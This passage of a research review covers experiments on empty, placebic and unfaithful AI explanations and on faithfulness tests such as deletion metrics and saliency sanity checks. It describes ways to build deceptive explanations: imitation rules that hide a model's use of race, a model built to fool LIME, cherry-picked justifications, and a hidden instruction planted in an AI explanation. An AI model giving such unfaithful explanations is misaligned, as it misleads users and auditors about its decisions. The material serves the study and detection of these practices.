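Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, ran what they believed was the first such experiment on an intelligent system. Thirty people used a mock-up of a phone app, with no working algorithm, to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones and ten saw "real" ones. In the placebic version, the app asked for the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The real version added that the algorithm would use them to calculate how many calories and nutrients she needed.

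On a five-point scale, the median answer to "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 with no explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones. Eight out of ten people in both the placebic group and the real group agreed that the scope and content of the explanations were "just right", which was the statement closest to satisfaction. Four people in each of these groups chose the salad that the app recommended for lunch, but nobody in the group without explanations did.

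Eiband and colleagues did not run significance tests on such small groups, and they cautioned that the results might not generalise. All the participants had a background in IT. The results suggest that placebic explanations can raise trust, but they don't establish that real explanations raise it no further. Real explanations did better on the direct question about trust.

The placebic texts were also not quite empty. One told users that they would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The reason is empty, but the text still promises the best result, and the people without explanations presumably never saw that promise. All four people who chose the salad after reading the placebic texts said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise and not to the reason attached to it.

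*Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, by Ooge, Kato and Verbert, found that ratings differed between real and empty explanations in a study of 37 pupils aged 13 to 18. The pupils used a website that recommended mathematics exercises. Unlike the diet app, it had a working algorithm, which used the results of similar pupils to predict how many attempts a pupil would need. The real explanation gave this prediction and a chart of other pupils' attempts. The empty explanation said only that the website's algorithm had calculated the recommendation.

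Pupils who saw the real explanation rated the website as significantly more transparent than pupils who saw the placebo. They also scored significantly higher on a measure of trust that combined several questions, though the real explanation had no advantage on a single question about trust. The placebo did not significantly raise any rating compared with no explanation, and some pupils complained that it told them nothing. However, pupils who saw the placebo accepted more recommendations than pupils who saw no explanation.

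With about 12 pupils per group and so many measures, any one of these results could be due to chance. They are still some evidence that people sometimes notice when an explanation is empty. Poor explanations can even lower people's opinion of a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that less meaningful explanations led users to underestimate an image classifier's accuracy.

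### Explanations that taught people chess

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested what people learned as well as what they thought. They recruited crowd workers to solve chess puzzles based on two tactics, including the fork, an attack on two pieces at once. When someone made a wrong move in the practice section, a program recommended the best move. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third saw a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved test puzzles without help.

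The score for each puzzle rewarded speed and accuracy:

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

Each puzzle took two correct moves, so someone who solved it without a mistake in 50 seconds scored 1/√(2 × 50), or 0.1. The average test score was 0.110 with no explanations, 0.102 with empty ones and 0.129 with useful ones. For someone who makes no mistakes, those scores correspond to about 41, 48 and 30 seconds. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant.

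These averages exclude the 44 per cent of test attempts in which participants did not finish, took more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. The proportion was almost the same in all three groups, so the exclusions probably did not create the difference.

Afterwards, 96 people rated how satisfied they were with the practice section and with the program, and how much the program's explanations had helped. None of these ratings differed significantly between the groups, so a researcher who relied on the survey would have missed the difference in learning. But with only about 30 people per group, a modest difference in satisfaction could easily have gone undetected.

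### Choosing when to claim a pension

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski reports a larger study by the same team. The 189 participants, in three groups of 63, decided when imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Someone who claims later gets larger monthly payments but fewer of them. After each practice answer, the website showed the best age for that case, as calculated by an online tool.

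Two of the groups also saw explanations. If the best age was 70, the empty explanation said that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. The useful one said that the person had a long lifespan and should file later to increase the monthly payments. In a test without explanations, people missed the best age by the following averages:

| Explanations during practice | Average test error |
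|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Empty | 3.05 years |
| Useful | 2.52 years |

The difference between useful and empty explanations was again significant. The advantage of useful explanations over none was not quite significant for these errors (p = 0.07), but it was significant for the bonuses people earned from the same answers.

People were almost equally satisfied with the AI agent whether the explanations were empty or useful. Shymanski reported no significant difference and also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin.

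The margin was 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. One calculation tests whether useful explanations are at least 0.5 points more satisfying, and another tests whether they are at least 0.5 points less satisfying. If the data are strong enough to reject both possibilities, the researcher concludes that the true difference is smaller than the margin. The p-value for the whole test is the larger of the two p-values.

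That p-value was 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. We can work out how close this was from the published statistics, which imply that useful explanations scored about 0.053 points higher, with a standard error of 0.266. Passing an equivalence test at the 5 per cent level is the same as having a 90 per cent confidence interval that lies entirely within the margin:

0.053 ± 1.66 × 0.266 = −0.39 to 0.49

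The upper end of the interval is just below 0.5. A margin of 0.45 would have changed the conclusion, as would a 95 per cent interval, which runs from about −0.47 to 0.58. The only reason given for choosing 0.5 is that the scale had seven points.

Two other equivalence tests in the same survey failed, one for satisfaction with the practice section and one for how much people thought the explanations had helped them. The published statistics imply that useful explanations scored about 0.44 points higher on helpfulness (95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.96), so people may well have noticed which explanations taught them something.

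The wording of the questions could account for part of the contrast. Only one of the three statements measuring satisfaction with the agent mentioned its explanations. The other two were about enjoying the agent and the collaboration, which participants could do just as much whether or not the messages taught them anything about pensions.

People with smaller errors on the test also gave higher ratings to the practice section and to the explanations' helpfulness (the correlations between error and rating were −0.39 and −0.32, respectively). They completed the survey after a test that displayed their errors, so those who had done well had a reason to think that the practice or the explanations had helped. Satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to test results.

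### Empty explanations were not more satisfying than none

Shymanski and colleagues expected empty explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation would, but this did not happen in either study. In the chess study, where all three groups rated the program, people without explanations seemed slightly more satisfied than the others, though the difference was not significant. The researchers suspected that they had annoyed people by blurring the rest of the screen whenever an explanation appeared.

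In the Social Security study, the group without explanations never received messages from the agent, so they rated only the practice section. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who saw empty explanations. But the survey statements were about how well the practice had prepared them for the test, and the empty explanations had not prepared anyone better. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison whether empty explanations make a system more pleasant to use.

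Shymanski also concluded from an equivalence test that people did about as well in the test with empty explanations as with none. The equivalence margin was half a year, which is wide, since even useful explanations improved results by only 0.35 years over none.

The chess study gave no sign that empty justifications satisfy people. This is a small piece of evidence against the most cynical reading of the satisfaction research, that people just like to see the word "because". Empty explanations may still have a modest effect that these studies were too small to detect.

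Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The Drawback of Insight*, measured agreement instead of satisfaction. They showed 225 people blurred photographs with labels from a simulated classifier. Some people saw only the label, while others also saw either an empty explanation ("This is a trophy because it looks like a trophy") or a meaningful one, which mentioned a gold-coloured cup and a white square base. The study reports no strong overall increase in agreement with the classifier from empty explanations, although Shymanski cites it for that finding.

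The effect depended on the person. People who were less comfortable with technology, or who scored higher on neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant emotions), agreed more with the classifier when it gave no explanation. The pattern was similar for empty and meaningful explanations, so these people may have been reacting to the extra text regardless of what it contained.

Pias and colleagues advise designers not to give explanations to anxious users. This does not follow from their results, because 12 of the 60 labels each person saw were wrong, and they did not separate agreement with correct labels from agreement with wrong ones. If explanations made anxious people reject more of the wrong labels, lower agreement would be an improvement.

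The largest of these experiments, reported in *In AI We Trust?* (Liu, 2021), had 491 participants. They used a website that claimed to detect fake news or assess personality, and it gave them no explanations, placebic ones or real ones. Liu also varied whether the system supposedly followed rules written by people or learned from data. Overall, explanations reduced uncertainty and raised trust. According to Shymanski, the placebic ones did this only when people thought a human was behind them.

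Shymanski describes a similar result from Lee and colleagues, in which empty explanations made human content moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. People may assume that a human who gives an empty explanation has a better reason in mind. If so, the photocopier result would be a poor guide to how people react to machines.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used two language models in place of human readers. The models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use, sometimes with a written narrative that explained the forecast. The researchers report that narratives raised the models' confidence without improving their accuracy. They concluded from a placebic control that the rise came from the presence of text, not its content. But in their first experiment, adding a narrative to the same data raised average confidence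 only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, and the difference was not significant. A language model's confidence rating is also weak evidence of how a person would feel.

Lukassen and colleagues cite the chess and Social Security studies for the claim that users find placebic and useful explanations equally satisfying. The claim overstates the evidence, which consists of one equivalence test that barely passed and one small study that found no significant difference.

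### Empty explanations can be true

The chess and Social Security studies give good reason to think that satisfaction ratings can miss how informative an explanation is. In both, a test showed a difference in what people had learned, but their satisfaction did not clearly reflect it. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing new explanations with placebic ones as well as with no explanation, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of having more to read.

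But an uninformative explanation can still be faithful. Filing at 70 did produce the most benefits, and an algorithm had calculated the pupils' exercises. In the loan example, lender A could tell the refused applicant that their score was below the threshold, which would be true but almost useless, whereas "your income is too low" would be specific and wrong.

Even an explanation that exactly records a system's calculations can give readers no information. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes an experiment with three robots much like those in the study by Ehsan and colleagues. One robot displayed the values it had calculated for its possible actions, but the researchers did not say what these numbers were or which action each belonged to. People with a background in AI associated the numbers with logical thinking and expected to be able to use them later. People without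 one could not understand the numbers and took that as a sign that the robot was intelligent.

Ehsan and Riedl call this an explainability pitfall, a harmful effect that the designer did not intend. They contrast pitfalls with dark patterns, in which a designer deliberately tricks users, and note that placebic explanations could be used this way. The same empty message could be a pitfall or a dark pattern, depending on why the designer chose it.

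None of this section's experiments with people gave them a false account of how a trained model had reached its output. The diet app had no algorithm. In the chess and Social Security studies, researchers wrote the useful explanations themselves, about tactics and pension rules they already understood. Pias and colleagues based their meaningful explanations on the features other people had used to recognise the blurred objects. The mathematics website had a working algorithm, but Ooge and colleagues compared a real explanation of it with an empty one, not a false one. To test whether satisfaction falls when an explanation is unfaithful, researchers have to keep the explanation informative and vary whether it is true of the model.

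## Experiments that make explanations more or less faithful

A researcher can make an explanation less faithful by describing a simpler model than the real one, highlighting random words, or having a chatbot invent the reasons. These changes usually also make the explanation less plausible. People who dislike random highlights may have noticed only that they make no sense, and might have disliked a faithful explanation that looked equally odd.

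### Simplified and scrambled explanations

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied the faithfulness of explanations for a working music recommender. They divided faithfulness into soundness, which is how truthful each part of an explanation is about the system, and completeness, which is how much of the system the explanation covers. A sound explanation can be incomplete if it is accurate but leaves out part of the system.

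The recommender found 15 listeners with tastes like the participant's, picked artists those listeners liked, and had 100 decision trees vote on individual songs. The soundest explanations showed four of the real trees. A less sound version showed one tree trained to imitate all 100, and the least sound showed a rule based on a single feature, such as loudness. The researchers varied completeness by changing how many similar listeners they listed and whether they included the recommender's confidence and a flow chart of the whole process.

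Seventeen people without a background in computer science took part, in four groups. They listened to up to eight recommended songs and said why they thought the program had chosen each one. The researchers scored each person's mental model, or idea of how the program worked, by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

Three of the four best scores came from people who saw explanations that were both very sound and very complete. Soundness alone did not help. People who saw the real trees but little else had some of the worst scores, perhaps because the complicated trees took up most of their attention. People with better mental models were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with the recommendations.

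Participants also rated whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important. The three lowest combined ratings came from the group of four that saw single-feature rules. One participant in that group could not understand why the explanations kept using loudness and never energy. But the group did not identify what was wrong. They rated their explanations as slightly more accurate than complete, although they were the least accurate and among the most complete. They may just have thought that one feature was too few, and the group is too small to tell.

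*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) reports a much larger experiment, with 327 participants and 286 usable responses. Each person sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive ones, then sorted the same tweets again while seeing a classifier's answers. The classifier was right 97, 76 or 3 per cent of the time. Some people saw only its answers. Others also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, which were either the words that most influenced the classifier's answers or random ones.

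The researchers tested the highlights without users by deleting all the other words and running the classifier on the four that remained. The classifier gave its original answer at least 97 per cent of the time with the faithful highlights, and between 72 and 77 per cent of the time with the random ones. Chance would give 50 per cent, so the random highlights were somewhat informative. The tweets averaged 14 or 15 words, so four random words will often include an important one.

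The table shows people's average trust on a questionnaire with a maximum score of 5.

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust the most, and explanations never raised trust. Random highlights significantly lowered trust in the classifier that was 76 per cent accurate, while faithful ones did not. Both kinds seem to have lowered trust in the best classifier, though a gap of 0.3 points between groups of about 32 people is borderline by the researchers' strict threshold.

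Papenmeier and colleagues also counted how often people abandoned a correct answer to follow the classifier's wrong one. With the best classifier, this happened in 36 per cent of possible cases with faithful highlights, 17 per cent with random ones and 6 per cent with none. The people without explanations said they trusted the classifier most, but were misled least often. This classifier made about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each person had roughly one chance to follow it into an error, and the percentages describe only a few people.

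A faithful explanation can make a mistake more convincing. If a classifier misjudges a friendly tweet because it contains a swear word, highlighting that word accurately shows the reason for the error, but it can also persuade readers that the classifier was right.

The faithful highlights were probably also more plausible than the random ones, so we cannot tell from the experiment which property people responded to. Papenmeier and colleagues recognised this and called for tests of explanations that look meaningful but are false.

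### Separating what looks right from what is true

Nourani and colleagues varied only the plausibility of the explanations. Sixty students reviewed 40 pictures of cats and dogs with labels from an imaginary classifier, which was right either 95 or 70 per cent of the time. The explanations were highlights that the researchers drew on the pictures by hand. "Strong" highlights marked features such as eyes, ears and snouts, while "weak" ones marked mostly background and nondescript fur. Some students saw no highlights. All the students then predicted whether the classifier would be right about 50 new pictures.

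Students who had seen weak highlights expected significantly fewer correct answers from the classifier than students who had seen strong highlights or none, although its record was the same for all three groups. Students who had seen strong highlights did not expect more correct answers than those who had seen none.

The experiment had no real classifier, so neither set of highlights was faithful or unfaithful, and the result does not show that people react against unfaithful explanations. Nourani and colleagues noted that a real classifier might rely on a patch of grass, much as the wolf classifier relied on snow. A faithful highlight would then look weak. The students' lower expectations may still have been reasonable, because a classifier that relies on the background could easily fail on new pictures.

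Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, varied plausibility and faithfulness separately. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine advising an organisation on which image classifiers to adopt. For each classifier, participants saw a picture with a highlighted area and a score from 0 to 1 for the highlight's faithfulness. The score represented how often the simple model behind the explanation gives the same or a similar output to the classifier when the picture changes slightly. The researchers invented very high and very low scores, and placed the highlights on either a relevant or an irrelevant area.

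One task used chest X-rays, which the doctors knew how to read. Another used male and female monarch butterflies, and the researchers taught only the students to tell them apart, so the doctors were the laypeople. Participants rated each classifier from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The table shows how much the ratings rose when the highlight was in the right place and when the faithfulness score was high. Each figure averages two comparisons from the paper.

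| Who judged what | Effect of a highlight in the right place | Effect of a high faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Students, X-rays | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Students taught about butterflies | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Doctors not taught about butterflies | 0.1 | 0.6 |

People who knew the subject preferred classifiers with highlights in the right place, even when they could see from a low score that the highlights did not describe the classifier. One doctor wrote that the heat maps mattered more than any score.

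Han and colleagues concluded that experts base their trust on agreement with what they already know, while laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence for the first claim is good, since all the differences behind it were statistically significant. The second claim is weaker, because only one of the four comparisons behind the laypeople's figures was significant, and on the X-rays the faithfulness score affected the doctors' ratings more than the students'. Laypeople who can't judge a highlight also have only the score to rely on.

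Participants in this study did not have to detect unfaithful explanations themselves, because they saw a faithfulness score beside each one. An applicant to lender A gets the message about income without its score of 0.05.

### False reasons that sound right

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) coined the term "bogus explanations" for explanations that sound plausible but have no connection to how a system works. In their experiment, 80 people guessed whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. They then saw predictions supposedly from an AI trained on the artists, countries and lyrics. The AI did not exist, and half the predictions were wrong.

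Forty of the participants saw a reason written by ChatGPT with each prediction. The researchers had picked a random line from the lyrics and instructed ChatGPT to explain the prediction as if that line had influenced it most. Of the 23 people who commented on how plausible the reasons were, 16 found them at least somewhat plausible and two said they were not. Some of the reasons praised a singer's delivery or a song's tempo, and nobody remarked that an AI trained on lyrics could not have known about these.

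People shown the bogus explanations reported slightly more trust. On a scale from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 with the explanations and −0.55 without, but only 31 people completed that questionnaire. The explanations did not make people more likely to follow the AI. People in both groups switched to the AI's answer about 8 per cent of the time when it contradicted their own. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

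The study shows that people can find invented reasons plausible. No group saw true reasons, so it does not show that people would have liked those less. Spillner and colleagues planned an experiment comparing bogus explanations with faithful ones that sound equally good, which would be a much more direct test.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, used a real model. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should consider when predicting whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. Race and gender topped the list of facts to leave out, while previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court topped the list to include. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the defendant's jail and court history, and had an algorithm write sets of if-then rules that imitated the model's outputs.

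In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's real rules or one of three imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Rules shown | Agreement with the model's outputs | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with race, gender and the two preferred facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
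| Imitation with the two preferred facts, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap as large as that between 9 and 88 per cent. The students trusted the misleading rules even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes.

Rules that never mention race can imitate a model that uses it if other facts about a defendant are closely correlated with race, just as a rule about income can predict most of lender A's decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that a misleading explanation can even agree with a model every time. In their proof, the model depends on one of two perfectly correlated facts, and the explanation names the other.

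The students' legal knowledge did not protect them either. They looked for race and gender, as a lawyer should, and most of their written comments justified their decision by whether these two facts were present. But knowing which reasons are acceptable does not help anyone find out whether a model used them. The experiment also demonstrates Herman's warning on a small scale. The researchers asked people what they expected a good model to use and optimised the explanation to match. The result was less faithful and much more trusted.

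An explanation can mislead people without containing a false statement. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) created a model to predict who would pass the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. The model predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicted everyone would pass.

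Eighty-three people, in three groups, judged eight candidates with the model's help. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who developed the model. The second also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other attributes, and profiles of similar past candidates. All this information was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

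The people with the most information agreed with the model 83 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the other two groups. They also trusted it significantly more than the people with the least information did. Their average satisfaction with the explanation was 34.2 points, against 26.4 in the other two groups. But no one in any group worked out the full rule. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people raised possible problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups.

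In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, these explanations were sound but badly incomplete, and the charts gave the false impression that the model considered grades. This is unusually direct evidence that satisfaction can rise when people learn nothing about how a model decides. Part of the rise may have been justified, because grades are relevant to whether a candidate will pass, even though the model ignored them.

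### What helps people notice

People in these experiments reacted most clearly against unfaithful explanations that were also nonsense. A person can dislike random highlights on tweets without knowing anything about the classifier. When an explanation is fluent and fits what readers expect, they need other evidence to judge whether it is faithful.

Seeing several explanations can give people reason for doubt. One music listener became suspicious when the explanations kept citing loudness. A participant in a Eurovision study noticed that the reasons were each plausible but contradicted each other. Lakkaraju and Bastani let a separate group of six law students explore different explanations of the bail model, including ones that showed how it treated defendants of different races and genders, and only one trusted the model. These numbers are very small, but they fit Le Merrer and Trédan's result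 that comparing cases can expose a false reason.

People can make such comparisons only if they read the explanations, and many do not. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues discovered this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025). Their participants predicted which university students would drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option. Although the participants had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent missed it.

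The researchers later decided that they had hidden it too well. But the AI had also agreed with every participant's first answer on that question, so they had little reason to read on. Across the 283 people analysed, participants spent only about half as long on a suggestion that agreed with them as on one that did not. People may therefore check a false reason least carefully when it supports the answer they expected.

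Knowledge of the subject helps people reject explanations that get the subject wrong. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that people unsure whether they could solve a problem were the most likely to accept a language model's wrong answer when a short explanation came with it. But a doctor can see when a highlight misses the diseased part of a lung without being able to tell whether a well-placed highlight shows what affected the output. Expertise may even make a false explanation more convincing if the explanation names the factors an expert would have used.

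Baer and colleagues designed their experiment so that knowledge and intuition could not help participants. They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, A and B. Highlights were supposed to mark the part of each graph that had determined its class. The highlights overlapped with the true part by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the participant's group. Participants practised on 20 graphs, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback.

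People predicted less accurately with 70 or 55 per cent overlap than with fully correct highlights. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive, and accuracy did not fall further when overlap dropped below 70 per cent. Faithfulness therefore affected what people learned, even though the graphs gave them no obvious way to tell whether a highlight was in the right place. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance, so faithfulness was not enough on its own. Some people predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

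Participants also rated the explanations and their own understanding in a survey. These ratings correlated with how well people predicted the AI only in the group with fully correct highlights. The finding was exploratory, and with about 50 people per group, the study could have missed a weak correlation in the other groups. If the finding is correct, people's ratings reflect their understanding only when the explanations are faithful.

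## Tests of faithfulness that do not ask users

Baer and colleagues knew how correct their explanations were because they had built the simulated AI themselves. Nobody knows a real neural network that well, so researchers change something, such as the input or the model's internal weights, and check whether the model then behaves as the explanation implies.

### Deleting the words an explanation cites

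Many explanations of text classifiers highlight the words that supposedly mattered. If a highlighted word did matter, deleting it should make the model less confident in its answer. Keeping only that word should leave the model almost as confident as before. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, used both ideas to score explanations on seven collections of text:

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the cited words)

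sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(cited words alone)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to its original answer. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency (the name is confusing, because a low score means that the cited words are sufficient).

Suppose a classifier gives "A slow start, but a wonderful film" a 0.90 probability of being a positive review, and "Not a bad film" a probability of 0.80. The table shows scores for two possible explanations of each prediction, using invented probabilities.

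| Review | Cited word | p without it | Comprehensiveness | p with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slow start, but a wonderful film | wonderful | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| A slow start, but a wonderful film | film | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Not a bad film | not | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Not a bad film | film | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

For the first review, "wonderful" is the better explanation by both measures. For the second, the two measures give different results. Deleting "not" reverses the meaning, so "not" scores much higher on comprehensiveness. But "not" on its own sounds negative, so "film" scores better on sufficiency, even though it contributed little to the judgement.

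Disagreements like this are unavoidable. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proves that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third common measure, infidelity, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) also found conflicts in practice. It tested how reliably each measure scored relatively faithful explanations above random ones, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best. That is a reason to use these two, though distinguishing relatively faithful explanations from random ones is a low standard.

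DeYoung and colleagues scored three ways of ranking words by importance, along with random rankings. Attention uses weights that a neural network assigns to words as it processes them. The gradient measures how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in a word's numerical representation. The third method was LIME. The researchers deleted the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and averaged the results. They also measured how well each ranking matched the passages that people had marked as evidence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. These are the results for film reviews:

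| Ranking | Match with people's choices | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention matched people's choices best but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods. Someone choosing a method by how sensible its highlights looked would probably have picked attention. LIME had higher comprehensiveness than attention in all seven collections, while attention matched people's choices better in five. However, the test may favour LIME, because LIME observes how the model's output changes when the text is altered, which is close to what the test measures.

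Some models make this kind of test unnecessary. One component selects a snippet of the text and a second makes the prediction from that snippet alone, so DeYoung and colleagues treat the snippet as faithful by construction. This doesn't explain why the first component selected that snippet. It could in principle compute an answer first and then select words that convey it.

### What it means to remove something

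A classifier trained on whole film reviews may respond oddly to a review cut down to the word "not". A fall in confidence after a deletion could therefore mean that the deleted words mattered, or only that the remaining text is unlike the training data. DeYoung and colleagues mention an alternative called ROAR, which retrains the model for each fraction of the input that the researchers remove. The model is then trained on shortened inputs, but it is a different model from the one the researchers wanted to explain.

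Researchers also have to decide what replaces the missing information. They can delete a word or replace it with a blank marker, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* does, but they have to give a fact such as income some other value. The refused loan applicant's income and postcode were both coded 0, so replacing either with 0 would change nothing, and the true and false reasons would both score zero. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) acknowledges that no single definition of a missing feature can fully capture a model's behaviour, and tests explanations under several definitions.

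Another common test is surrogate agreement, or how often a simple stand-in gives the same output as the model. The score depends heavily on which cases the researcher tests. Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading rules scored highly because the cases that would have exposed them were rare. LIME has a different weakness because it tests agreement on artificial variations of a single input. *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023) describes an earlier study that built a racist model to fool LIME. Such a model can discriminate against real people but not on LIME's artificial inputs, so the explanation names harmless factors.

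### Scrambling the model

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these maps depend on the classifier at all. They took a trained network and replaced its weights, which store what it has learned, with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. If a map of a bird picture looked the same after all the weights had been replaced, it could not have been describing what the network had learned.

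Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed this check because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers scrambled. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. In a second check, the researchers trained networks on pictures with randomly shuffled labels, which forced the networks to memorise the answers. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

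Looking at the maps was a poor way to detect these failures. Some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. People may find an outline of a bird convincing because it shows where the bird is.

Other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's brightness. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so their products are 0 whatever the network has learned, and the map tends to show the digit's shape even for a scrambled network. Scrambling did change the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against an answer, but Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could easily miss this.

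Some of the failures may be due to the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data and the task. It used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label, so a good map had to highlight only that object. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. Its earlier failure is still a good reason not to trust a map just because it outlines the right object, but it does not prove that the method is useless. Passing is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map can change with the model's weights and still be wrong about which parts of the picture affected the model's output.

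### A respectable reason for almost any decision

The tests described so far require access to the model, or at least permission to run it many times. Someone who receives a decision usually has neither. Zhou and Joachims asked how far a dishonest organisation could exploit this by offering justifications that are simple, relevant and statistically sound.

The study used records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whose risk of reoffending had been scored by a commercial tool called COMPAS. A justification could cite up to two or three facts about a person's criminal record and current charge, but not their race, sex or age. It had to state that people with these facts were significantly more or less likely to reoffend than the whole group. For example, it could state that people charged with a felony who have two juvenile felony convictions are significantly less likely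 to reoffend. Anyone could check the claim against past records.

The researchers generated every justification that passed this test in 4,937 of the records, then tried to defend decisions about the other 1,235 people. The decisions came from four systems. One used the real COMPAS predictions, one ranked people by race, one was always right, and one was random. With up to three facts allowed, the organisation could justify 91.6 per cent of the COMPAS decisions, 88.3 per cent of the racist ones and 83.5 per cent of the random ones.

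In over 68 per cent of cases, a usable justification existed for either decision, because each person belongs to many groups. Someone's current charge may put them in a group that reoffends more than average, while their clean juvenile record puts them in one that reoffends less. The organisation can choose whichever group supports its decision. Searching so many combinations also turns up some differences due to chance, and the significance test did not correct for this.

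Each of these statements can be true of the records without describing the system that made the decision. But the study had no human participants and assumed that people would accept a justification that met its requirements.

Comparing cases makes the deception harder. If the organisation tells one person that they are low-risk because of a certain conviction, it should not rate many others with the same conviction as high-risk. To measure such conflicts, Zhou and Joachims took each justification the organisation gave, found everyone it could describe, and calculated what share of them had received the same decision. They call the average share "sufficiency", but it differs from the measure of the same name for highlighted words. The table shows this average for justifications with up to three facts, first with race excluded and then allowed.

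| Decision system | Average agreement, race excluded | Average agreement, race allowed |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS predictions | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| Ranked by race | 0.617 | 0.923 |
| Always right | 0.668 | 0.681 |
| Random | 0.498 | 0.503 |

The official justifications, which exclude race, contain many conflicts that nobody could see in a single case. But an auditor could not tell from the first column alone that the second system was racist. A system that is always right scores only slightly above the second system's 0.617, because even an honest statement with three facts can't fit everyone. Zhou and Joachims found no natural threshold for bad faith.

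The jump from 0.617 to 0.923 is much more revealing. An auditor who suspects that race is the hidden reason for the decisions can write justifications that include race and check whether they fit the decisions better. The auditor must suspect the right factor and have a large set of decisions, but does not need any explanation from the organisation.

### Hints planted in a question

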